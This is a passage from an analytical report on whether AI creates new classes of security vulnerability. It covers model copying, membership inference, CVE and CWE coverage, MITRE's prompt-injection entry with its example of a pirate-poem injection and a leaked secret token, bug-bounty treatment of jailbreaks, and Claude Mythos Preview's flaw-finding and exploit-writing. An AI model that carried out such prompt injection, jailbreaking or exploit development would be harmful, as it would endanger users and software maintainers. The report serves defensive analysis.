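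Websites already use the same remedies against bulk copying, such as query limits, checks on new accounts and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct copying may be fairly easy to stop, but that stopping companies from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. Those conversations come from real customers, so they look normal to the company that sells access to the model.

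### Working out what was in the training data

Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They work because a model usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease and lets outsiders query it. An attacker who already has Tom's other medical details submits them and measures the model's error. If the error is below the average for training examples, Tom was probably in the data and so probably has the disease. In stronger versions, the attacker trains extra models with and without a given record to learn how much difference it makes. Related attacks reconstruct whole records or estimate what share of the training data has some sensitive property.

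The same kind of leak has long affected statistical databases, which release totals and averages but no individual records. Suppose the web shop publishes an average salary of £30,000 for its ten employees. Tom leaves, and the shop publishes a new average of £29,000 for the remaining nine. Anyone can subtract 9 × £29,000 from 10 × £30,000 and learn that Tom earned £39,000.

The main remedy, differential privacy, was developed for such releases and also works for models. It adds random noise so that one person's record has only a limited effect on the result. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, the definition requires:

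```
P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it)
```

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the pixel limit. At ε = 0.1, including Tom's record can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. At the ε of 19.61 that the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 release, it could make a result up to about 330 million times more likely, so the formula alone guarantees very little privacy. Real leakage can be far lower than this worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend audits, in which developers plant distinctive fake records in the training data and test how well an attacker could detect them.

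Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction, but not the copying of a model, and it has done poorly at hiding properties of whole groups. More noise also makes a model less accurate. That trade-off exists for databases too, but Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which near-optimal accuracy on some tasks requires a model to memorise individual examples. A database owner can also delete Tom's row, but a model has no such row, so removing his influence completely may mean retraining it.

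### How the attacks fare on the four tests

The table compares each attack with its closest older counterpart, using the four tests of novelty.

| Attack and older counterpart | Different cause? | Broken assumption? | Does the old remedy fail? | Does known detection fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples; evading a detector | Partly: there is no exact standard to match | Yes: that high test accuracy means reliability on similar inputs | Yes | Yes: detecting them is as hard as resisting them |
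| Poisoning; supply-chain tampering | Mostly no: both rely on untrusted material | Yes: that more clean data dilutes the bad | Prevention works on small datasets; repair fails | Often: ordinary tests don't contain the trigger |
| Model copying; reverse engineering | No | Partly: that a program on a private server is hard to copy | It was always incomplete | No: account monitoring finds some of it |
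| Training-data inference; statistical databases | No | No | No, but it costs accuracy | No: audits can measure it |

Adversarial examples have the best claim to be a new class of vulnerability, but they came with trained models in general, well before today's AI. Spam filters already had the problem in 2004. Poisoning is a borderline case. The old remedy, vetting every document, would prevent it, and a flaw isn't new just because the remedy is too expensive. However, someone who discovers a backdoor in a finished model has no equivalent of deleting the bad code. The other two attacks are old flaws in a new setting.

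A new class of vulnerability can matter little in practice, because its novelty depends on its causes and remedies, while attackers choose whatever method is easiest. Criminals who can get past a face check with a wig have no reason to calculate pixel changes. This is consistent with CISA's advice to secure the host systems first.

That could change as the calculations become easier to carry out. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The best combination of agents broke 37 percent of defences in real research code, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent. Much stronger models have appeared since. Most of the sceptics' evidence about what attackers bother to do predates such agents.

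Model copying, by contrast, is an old kind of attack that now matters a great deal. It is the only one of the four that Anthropic and US agencies say rivals have carried out on an industrial scale.

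## How well AI flaws fit existing vulnerability records and security standards

There is a settled routine for handling flaws that researchers find in ordinary software. The maker publishes a CVE record and matches it to a type of weakness in CWE, the researcher may collect a reward, and customers install the fix. Companies must follow such routines to meet security standards. If AI had brought nothing new, this routine should work for AI flaws without changes.

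This test is rough because the routine has also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, MITRE added four CWE entries after Spectre. Why the routine changed is therefore better evidence than the fact that it changed.

### CVE records for AI products

The largest count of AI-related vulnerability records comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security vendor Trend Micro. They searched 330,239 CVE records for keywords, checked the matches with a language model, and found 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. AI's share of each year's new records rose from 0.95 percent in 2018 to 4.42 percent in 2025.

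Their definition of "AI-related" is broad. Just over half of the 6,086 records concern graphics processors and other hardware, including the drivers that let a computer use them, and most of these are memory errors. The security company Expel used a narrower definition and was tracking just over 1,250 records for 50 types of AI product, according to *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*.

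The ten most common flaw types in Girnus and colleagues' data all occur in software that has nothing to do with AI. Cross-site scripting is the most common, with 62 records, followed by code injection with 45. The unsafe loading of saved data, which is how a model file can run an attacker's code, is third with 38. The rest of the top ten includes missing authorisation and server-side request forgery. However, only 664 of the 6,086 records had a CWE type, and the top ten cover about half of those, so the data can't establish what share of all AI-related records are ordinary flaws.

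Even a new kind of product can have mostly old flaws. Girnus and colleagues found no vulnerability records in 2024 for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, and 95 in 2025. More than 60 percent of the flaws in these servers were injection flaws, in which the server lets outside text become part of a command. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for packages that use language models and similarly found that "no distinct LLM-specific implementation weakness emerges". One of its examples is spacy-llm, a language-processing package whose flawed handling of text templates let an attacker run code.

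Attackers also exploit AI products, roughly in proportion to their share of the records. The security company VulnCheck identified 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and CyberScoop reported that almost 6 percent were in AI products. Content management systems, which run many websites, accounted for nearly a third.

### The outdated video component

The old copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's red team found in an AI video service shows what a good fit looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attack in four steps:

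1. The team scanned the services that the application used.
2. They made a malicious playlist file, which lists the addresses where a video program should fetch pieces of a video.
3. They uploaded the file to the service.
4. They watched the service's replies for details of internal resources.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded the weakness as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, and described the attacker's methods with three entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. Another company with the same problem could look up the CWE entry and apply the same remedy.

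The paper's other four case studies fit less well. In one, a model that refused a typed request for illegal content often complied when the team overlaid the request on an image. In another, the team built an automated telephone scammer from a language model and speech software. The remaining two tested how a chatbot responds to a distressed user and whether an image generator depicts bosses and secretaries according to gender stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the weaknesses as poor safety training or model bias, without a CWE number.

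Five cases are too few to estimate how often AI flaws lack a CWE number, and Microsoft chose them to illustrate different lessons. The last two also involve no attacker, so they aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. But the image attack involves one, and a product team that looked up "insufficient safety training" in CWE would not find a tested fix.

### Old labels on flaws that involve a model

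A flaw can also be recorded under an existing category when its cause is unfamiliar. Suppose the web shop adds an assistant that turns customers' questions into SQL commands and runs them. An attacker words a question so that the model writes a command that returns every customer's address. The shop might report this as SQL injection, CWE-89, and an analyst would then count it as an ordinary flaw. Yet a parameterised query would not prevent it, because the model writes the whole command. The shop would have to limit what the assistant's database account can read.

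*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in which a model's output or decision affects another part of the system. Four types of injection and code-execution weakness made up 65.9 percent of them, a much greater concentration than in conventional software or in other software built around language models. The flaws were also more likely to be rated critical. The study concludes that CWE categories can't fully describe the model's role in the attack.

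This partly undercuts the finding that language-model packages have no weaknesses unique to them. Both studies found many injection flaws, but *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* classified them by CWE type, while the later study also examined how the model contributed. The model's contribution matters more than the CWE type to someone choosing a remedy.

### What CWE has added for AI

In April 2026 MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the parts of CWE that matter most for AI. It lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Thirteen are general ones, such as command injection and missing authorisation, and four are specific to AI:

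| Entry | The mistake |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | An automated recognition system fails to detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a model with settings that cause too many errors |

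MITRE's classification of these entries is unsettled. It also put three of the four in its group of general weaknesses, which it says often appear in software without AI. That makes little sense for an entry about prompts. MITRE admits that it still has trouble distinguishing attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. But it leans towards the continuity view, saying that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from common software weaknesses.

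*CWE-1427*, MITRE's entry on prompts, is the most relevant to the dispute over prompt injection. It treats the weakness as a type of command injection, a similarity that David C warns developers not to rely on. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November.

MITRE's first example shows why the resemblance is tempting. A chatbot explains the difference between two CWE entries whose numbers the user supplies. An attacker types a number followed by a request for a pirate poem, and the model writes one. MITRE's fix is to accept only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits. This works completely, but only because the program doesn't need free text. The same fix wouldn't work for a recruiter's program that has to read CVs.

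In the second example, the developer's instructions contain a secret token, and a user gets the model to reveal it. MITRE adds an instruction to refuse such requests and says that this significantly reduces the risk. That is optimistic, since *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested defences of this kind and all of them eventually failed. MITRE also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt, which is much better because it makes this leak impossible without relying on the model to refuse.

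In CWE-1427, its entry for prompt injection, MITRE rates "proper sanitization" of user input as highly effective. That is true of narrow inputs such as CWE numbers, but not of free text such as a CV, for which the entry mostly suggests ways to make an attack less likely.

The entry may not cover the CV attack. MITRE says a different entry might be needed for jailbreaks, or for prompts that include material from an untrusted third party, as in indirect prompt injection. None of the other three AI entries clearly fits a hidden line in a CV, although CWE-1426 could apply if the recruiter's software accepts the model's score without checking it.

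GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, which is very few for an attack that researchers have demonstrated against so many products. The newest record shown, from August 2026, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. Planted text could bypass the step that asks for consent before an agent runs a command on the computer. The flaw affected versions before 0.8.0, so users could fix it by upgrading. Prompt injection fits a CVE record well when, as here, the damage depends on a broken check in ordinary code.

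CWE's structure has changed too. Version 5.0, which MITRE announced in *News & Events* (2026), lets an entry state the phase of AI development in which a mistake arises or a remedy applies. This is useful for flaws such as poisoned data, which enters during training, a phase that ordinary software doesn't have. But the same release added special phases for hardware, so the change is weak evidence that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

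### Flaws that never receive a record

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, argues that CVE identifiers should generally apply to applications and frameworks, not to models. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some are flaws in the software around the model. Others are supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA wants to track by other means. The rest are statistical behaviours, including memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial examples. NVIDIA says these behaviours don't meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability and that developers should handle them when they design the application.

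There is a practical case for this rule. A CVE record helps customers check whether they have the affected version and what to replace it with. If nearly every image model is open to adversarial examples, a separate record for each would help customers very little. NVIDIA also has an interest in the rule, since it would spare its own models from such records.

The rule makes CVE counts poor evidence against the view that new technologies create new classes of vulnerability. Suppose testers find 100 flaws in an AI product, of which 60 are ordinary programming errors and 40 are ways to make the model misbehave. If only the 60 receive records, a later analyst will find that every recorded flaw is ordinary. Adversarial examples, the strongest candidates for a new class among attacks on trained models, would all be among the 40 without records.

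Counts also depend on who has been looking for flaws. AI-related records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's security audit of TensorFlow, its software for building models. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) proposed a finer count that separates attacks on models from supply-chain flaws and from flaws unrelated to AI. This would distinguish a driver bug from an attack that fools an image model, but it would still miss flaws that aren't on the CVE list.

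Specialised databases have not filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI "lacks a widely accepted standard" for categorising its weaknesses and describes existing efforts as incomplete or inconsistent. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, listed 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. It also mixes security with other concerns. One report describes a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" differently depending on the country that followed.

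Krawczyk and colleagues also want better indicators of compromise, the clues that a system has been attacked. A traditional indicator is the fingerprint of a malicious file, which identifies exact copies. This already works for some malicious model files found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But even slight further training changes a model's file and therefore its fingerprint, while a hidden backdoor may survive. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting a technique that malware analysts already use, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, to models and training data. Closing this gap would therefore mean extending old methods more than replacing them.

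### Whether old reporting rules can work for AI

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues defend the most pessimistic position in a paper also called *Mind the Gap*, first released in 2024 and later revised. It is unrelated to the study of races between check and use that has the same title. They argue that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", and they give seven differences between AI and ordinary software:

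- **Secrecy.** Companies rarely share their models and data, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw.
- **Shared weaknesses.** The same kinds of attack work on most models, so reporting that a particular model is vulnerable adds little.
- **Frequency.** An attack may consist of one altered input, and there can be a huge number of those.
- **Weak remedies.** Developers often can't fix the flaw they learn about.
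- **Unclear origin.** The cause may lie in the data, in a reused model or in the code, and proving which may be impossible.
- **Versatility.** Confusing red with green is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.
- **Blurred boundaries.** An attacker can steal a model by questioning it or by copying its file, and the victim may not distinguish the two.

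Bieringer and colleagues' strongest point is that remedies for AI flaws are weak. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits an agreed time before publishing so that the maker can fix it. If no fix is possible, the waiting period loses most of its purpose. Bieringer and colleagues suggest sharing harmful inputs in batches, so that developers would have time to restrict access to the current model and could use the inputs to train the next one.

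The argument from secrecy is weaker. Much commercial software is also secret, yet CVE covers it. However, a researcher can usually run a copy of a commercial program, whereas many AI models run only on the company's own servers. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the same cause of a flaw on a public model, but they admit that this works only if someone can identify the cause.

Their proposals are also milder than the phrase "doomed to fail" suggests. They identify eight shortcomings and call five of them simple, and many of their solutions extend existing tools. For example, an AI bill of materials would extend the software bill of materials to cover a product's data and models. Their most ambitious proposal is an independent body that would receive confidential reports, check them and publish what it safely can. It would mainly aim to learn which weaknesses attackers exploit,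 since the weaknesses themselves are largely known.

Writing for CISA in 2023, Lai and Spring took the opposite view, that AI engineers "must institute" vulnerability identifiers such as CVE. But they accepted that some practices would need additions, and named data management as an area where AI differs in important ways. Bieringer and colleagues give a TensorFlow flaw as an example of a CVE record relevant to AI.

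The two sides therefore agree about flaws in the surrounding software and disagree mainly about where to report other flaws. With a separate system for AI, someone would have to decide at the outset whether each incident belongs there. That is difficult when a stolen model looks the same however the thief obtained it, which favours CISA's shared starting point. A single system would still need a way to handle reports that don't end in a patch.

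### Which AI flaws companies pay for

Bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws, are evidence of what those companies treat as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws.

They extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from these policies, counting each vendor's mention of a type of flaw separately, so prompt injection appears 14 times. They divided the mentions into three groups. Flaws in AI systems (23 percent), such as access to another customer's data, are those that a vendor defines by the requirement they break. Flaws in AI models (41 percent) include prompt injection and poisoning. Problems with AI features (36 percent) include harmful or false answers.

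| Group and selected types | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems, all types** | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| **AI models, all types** | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Model extraction (copying) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| **AI features, all types** | 25 | 25 | 50% |
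| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw as a vulnerability when it breaks a traditional security requirement. If a stranger reads a customer's address, the shop has a confidentiality problem whether the cause was SQL injection or prompt injection. The maker of Cursor, an AI programming tool, did not list AI flaws in its policy, but it fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The existing rules worked because they cover a flaw's result, and letting an attacker run code is serious whatever the cause.

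Eight vendors attributed their exclusions to a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five said that the problem was not reproducible. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that problems with model security "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This statement supports Bieringer and colleagues' point about remedies, although a company also saves money by not paying for flaws it can't fix.

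Of 33 vendor programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same rewards as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues' figures describe written policies, not how vendors handled reports, and their data end in August 2025. Most of the vendors' policies don't mention AI, which could mean that the vendors consider the old rules sufficient or that they haven't thought about it. For many types, a few policy changes would alter the percentages considerably.

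The disputes over harmful and false answers are partly about requirements rather than flaws. Many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, although, as Piao and colleagues point out, nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct one. A chatbot that writes the letter may leak nothing, change no one's records and remain available to everybody, so it breaks none of the three traditional requirements. In this respect, AI has changed what people want a product to guarantee much more than cloud computing and phones did.

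### NIST's overlays and ETSI's baseline

NIST chose to modify its existing security rules for AI instead of writing new ones. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular setting by selecting controls, adjusting them and adding guidance. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

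This approach assumes that many existing controls still apply to AI systems. The catalogue already requires least privilege, for example, so an overlay can explain what that means for an agent's tools without adding a new control. An overlay helps less where no existing control is adequate, such as when a job applicant writes her CV to manipulate the model that must read it, seeking only a better score.

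ETSI, a European standards body, instead wrote a separate baseline for AI. Its Technical Specification 104 223, published in 2025 and based on a British government code of practice, has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Although the document is new, many of its requirements are not:

| Relation to older practice | Examples from ETSI's baseline |
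|---|---|
| Reused | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities; control access to systems and data |
| Adapted | Limit how fast outsiders can query a model, to hinder copying; test again after a major update, as if the model were new |
| Largely specific to AI | Record where public training data came from, in case it proves to be poisoned; keep a log of changes to the developer's prompts |

Even the last row has precedents, since software companies have long tracked their components and logged changes to their settings. With AI products, they also need to track prompts, because changing one sentence of a prompt can alter how a product behaves, and without a log nobody may be able to work out why.

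NIST's overlays and ETSI's baseline differ more in form than in substance, because both apply many established controls to models, data and prompts. ETSI allows for the limits of patching by requiring developers to provide security updates where possible and to have plans for reducing the risk where they can't.

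## Whether faster attacks change what security requires

The speed view's main example is patching. Suppose the web shop takes 30 days to test and install a patch for a flaw. If attackers need 60 days to build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, the shop has no exposure. If they need 5 days, it has 25 days of exposure. Its patching routine has then failed, even though the flaw is of an old kind and the staff work as fast as before.

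| When the exploit appears | Exposure if the shop patches in 30 days | Exposure if it patches in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | None | None |
| 5 days after the patch | 25 days | None |
| 1 day after the patch | 29 days | 2 days |
| 7 days before the patch | 37 days | 10 days |

Patching ten times faster removes most of the exposure as long as the exploit comes after the patch. If the exploit comes a week before the patch, installing the patch immediately still leaves seven days in which the shop needs other protection.

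### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Google's threat researchers put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means exploitation began, on average, before the patch came out. Google Cloud says exploitation before a patch is now routine.

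However, the average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit three flaws 10 days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is −7 days, yet prompt patching would have stopped three of the four attacks. The series also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The CVE list grew by about 47,800 records in 2025.

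There was also no surge in zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, tracked 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023.

Attackers who wait for a patch before exploiting a flaw have often been slow because exploits are hard to build. CPO Magazine reports that in Mandiant's data for 2023, the median time between the disclosure of such a flaw and its first exploitation was 15 days. AI could remove much of that delay.

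The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) cites a public tracker, the Zero Day Clock, that puts the time to exploitation in 2026 at less than a day. The Alliance, an industry group, gives the figure as hours in one passage and minutes in another. It also concedes that the damage has not grown in proportion, and that many of the worst recent incidents began with stolen credentials, social engineering or a compromised supplier. ComplexDiscovery reports that IBM found exploits to be the leading cause of attacks, but they accounted for only 40 percent of the incidents IBM observed, and faster patching would do little about the rest.

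### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they searched for unknown flaws:

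1. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, they assigned each file to a separate agent, with a short request to find a vulnerability.
4. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and either reported a flaw with a demonstration or reported that there was none.
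5. A final agent filtered out trivial reports.

In one case, after a single request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of the server. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copies part of an incoming message into a 96-byte buffer but checks only that the data stays under a limit of 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end. This is an ordinary buffer overflow, and several standard defences happened not to cover that code.

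Other headline findings were less dangerous. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The thousand runs that found it cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

A test on known flaws supports the speed view more strongly. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 memory flaws that others had already reported in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The two exploits they describe in detail each took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Aitel and Geer (2025) had predicted in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that every patch would in effect become a public disclosure, because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was.

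Both exploits need an account on the machine and a setting that most hardened systems disable, but they suggest that the 15-day delay of 2023 may no longer protect anyone. In Verizon's 2025 figures, the median time to patch a critical flaw was 43 days. If an exploit takes one day to develop, a company that takes that long to patch is exposed for 42 days.

Carlini and colleagues mostly describe memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. They chose these partly because a tool can confirm them automatically and partly because the team knew them well, so the mix of flaws reflects what the team looked for as well as what the software contained. Anthropic (2026) later published a list of 95 CVE records for flaws its models found. Of these, 65 involve access outside the bounds of memory or use of memory the program had already released. Three are SQL injections and one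 is a server-side request forgery. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw.

### How many findings people have checked

Carlini and colleagues described thousands of serious flaws, but human experts had reviewed only 198 reports by then. The experts' severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89 percent of those. Hamiel (2026), in *A Reasoned Take On Mythos For Security Leaders*, objects that Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 198 reports or give a false alarm rate, and that results for memory errors may not hold for other kinds of flaw. Hamiel works for Kudelski Security, which sells security services.

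Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) answered part of this objection in May. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6 percent as real, but only 62.4 percent as both real and of high or critical severity. The 198 reports had therefore given too favourable an impression of the model's severity ratings. The figures for all severities and all Claude models, as of 2 November, show where the work has piled up:

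| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. The security company VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's success rate in September, because the public record then contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. In one case, the maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, found one vulnerability across five reports. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it.

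Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company withholds details so that attackers can't use them before a fix exists. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check most of the total. Even on a sceptical reading, thousands of confirmed flaws remain unpatched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

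### How long defenders keep their head start

Finding flaws is only part of an attack. In April the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* noted that Mythos Preview could not yet reliably attack hardened networks by itself. By May, according to Anthropic, it had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

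Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gave about 50 partners time to repair their software first. That advantage lasts only until attackers have a similar model. The Cloud Security Alliance thought open-weight models, which anyone can download, might catch up in six months to a year. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, comparable open-weight models would have arrived by about November.

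A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither when an attacker runs the model on their own computer.

### Flaws in AI-written code

AI also increases the amount of code that can contain flaws. If the web shop's developers use it to write three times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, they produce three times as many flaws, but reviewers don't become three times faster.

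In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared flaws in AI-written and human-written code. They built a detector to tell the two apart, then ran it on changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025 and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records.

| Measure | AI-written code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Median severity, out of 10 | 7.00 | 7.10 |
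| Mean severity, out of 10 | 6.77 | 6.69 |
| Attackers can reach the flaw over a network | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Attackers need local access | 6.8% | 11.4% |

The difference in severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Easier access over a network matters more in practice, because an attacker can try such a flaw on thousands of websites without first getting into any of them. But AI may not be the cause of the easier access, since developers use AI heavily for web software, which is on a network anyway.

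The detector is the study's main weakness. It classified 71.8 percent of test files correctly, but all the human-written test files dated from 2008 to 2010, so its accuracy on modern human code is uncertain. It also labeled 60 to 68 percent of contributions in 2022 as AI-written. That share is implausibly high for a year when AI coding tools had only begun to spread, which suggests that the detector mislabeled much human code. Such errors usually make the measured difference between two groups smaller, so the true difference could be larger than the one in the table.

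Wang and colleagues conclude that AI introduces no "entirely new classes of bugs" but repeats a narrow set of old mistakes, such as failing to encode output or misusing cryptography. They found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. A popular model can give the same flawed answer to thousands of developers, so a bad habit can now spread without programmers copying one another.

### What the Cloud Security Alliance wants changed

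*The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* is the most detailed statement of what the speed view implies for a company. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that security teams can no longer assume that a patch will arrive in time, and that routines designed for dozens of critical flaws a month will not cope with hundreds. Its timetable includes these changes:

- Within 45 days, prepare to install urgent patches continuously, and revise risk estimates that assume exploits are slow and scarce.
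- Within 90 days, list all systems and shut down the ones nobody needs.
- Within 12 months, let software contain an intrusion without waiting for a person's approval.
- Within 12 months, set up a permanent team that uses AI to find and fix flaws in the company's own software and in products it buys.

The Alliance also wants every security team to use AI agents, but warns that existing controls don't cover them. If the shop used agents to keep up with attacks on its older software, it would take on a new risk of prompt injection.

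Its advice on patching contains another conflict, which it acknowledges. Attackers sometimes plant malicious code in a legitimate update, so some companies wait a few days before installing updates in case someone else finds a problem. Waiting helps protect them from malicious updates but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws that the updates fix. The shop can't minimise both risks with a single rule, and will probably have to treat an urgent repair to its public website differently from a routine update to an internal tool.

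Some of the Alliance's claims go beyond its evidence. It suggests telling company boards that the programme will return risk to its level before Mythos, but offers no measurement of risk before or after Mythos. It also compares the task to the year 2000 problem, when programmers had to repair software that stored years as two digits. That work involved a single type of mistake and had a fixed deadline, whereas attackers' tools will keep improving after any 90-day plan ends.

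Much of the report nevertheless agrees with the continuity view. The Alliance says "the basics remain valid", and its recommendations include dividing networks into separate parts, stronger login methods and layered defence.

### Automated repair and the defenders' advantage

Schneier sets out a deliberately optimistic case in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay from April 2026. Once a defender patches a flaw, no attacker can use it against the repaired program. If AI searches new code for flaws before release, attackers may find little left to exploit. AI could also test a patch on a copy of the customer's system, which would shorten the delay while companies check that an update breaks nothing. In the most optimistic version, a network would continuously scan and repair its own software, although software licences would have to allow customers to do this.

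The outcome depends on several things that Schneier says nobody knows, including whether AI can find flaws in commercial programs without their source code. Carlini and colleagues reported the same day that their model had done this, by reconstructing plausible source code from compiled programs, and had found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

The speed and reliability of repairs are harder to predict. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported in open-source projects. Companies using a new tool with Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is mainly because the companies were repairing their own code, while most open-source projects rely on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the flaws also differ in severity, but it suggests that repair can be fast when one organisation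 controls the code, the tests and the release.

Customers also remain exposed until the maker's patch reaches their equipment, which may never happen. The web shop may own a security camera whose maker has gone out of business, and no AI can send that camera an official update. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on such old equipment if defenders can find its flaws but not repair them. A filter in front of the camera might then be the best available protection, much like the virtual patches Goldfarb recommends.

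He also warns that attackers will try to manipulate the defenders' own AI, for instance through prompt injection. An agent with permission to change every program on a network would be a very valuable target. Automated repair agents therefore need the same restrictions as other agents, such as tests and approvals that the model cannot override.

### Whether bugs are sparse or dense

Aitel and Geer ask whether bugs are sparse or dense, because that determines the value of finding one. Removing one bug from a program that has six is a real improvement, but removing one from a program that has 6,000 makes no practical difference, so the money spent finding it is wasted.

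The two cases differ because attackers and defenders search separately. Suppose a program has N exploitable flaws, its maker fixes m of them, and an attacker independently discovers one of the original N at random. The chance that the maker has already fixed it is:

```
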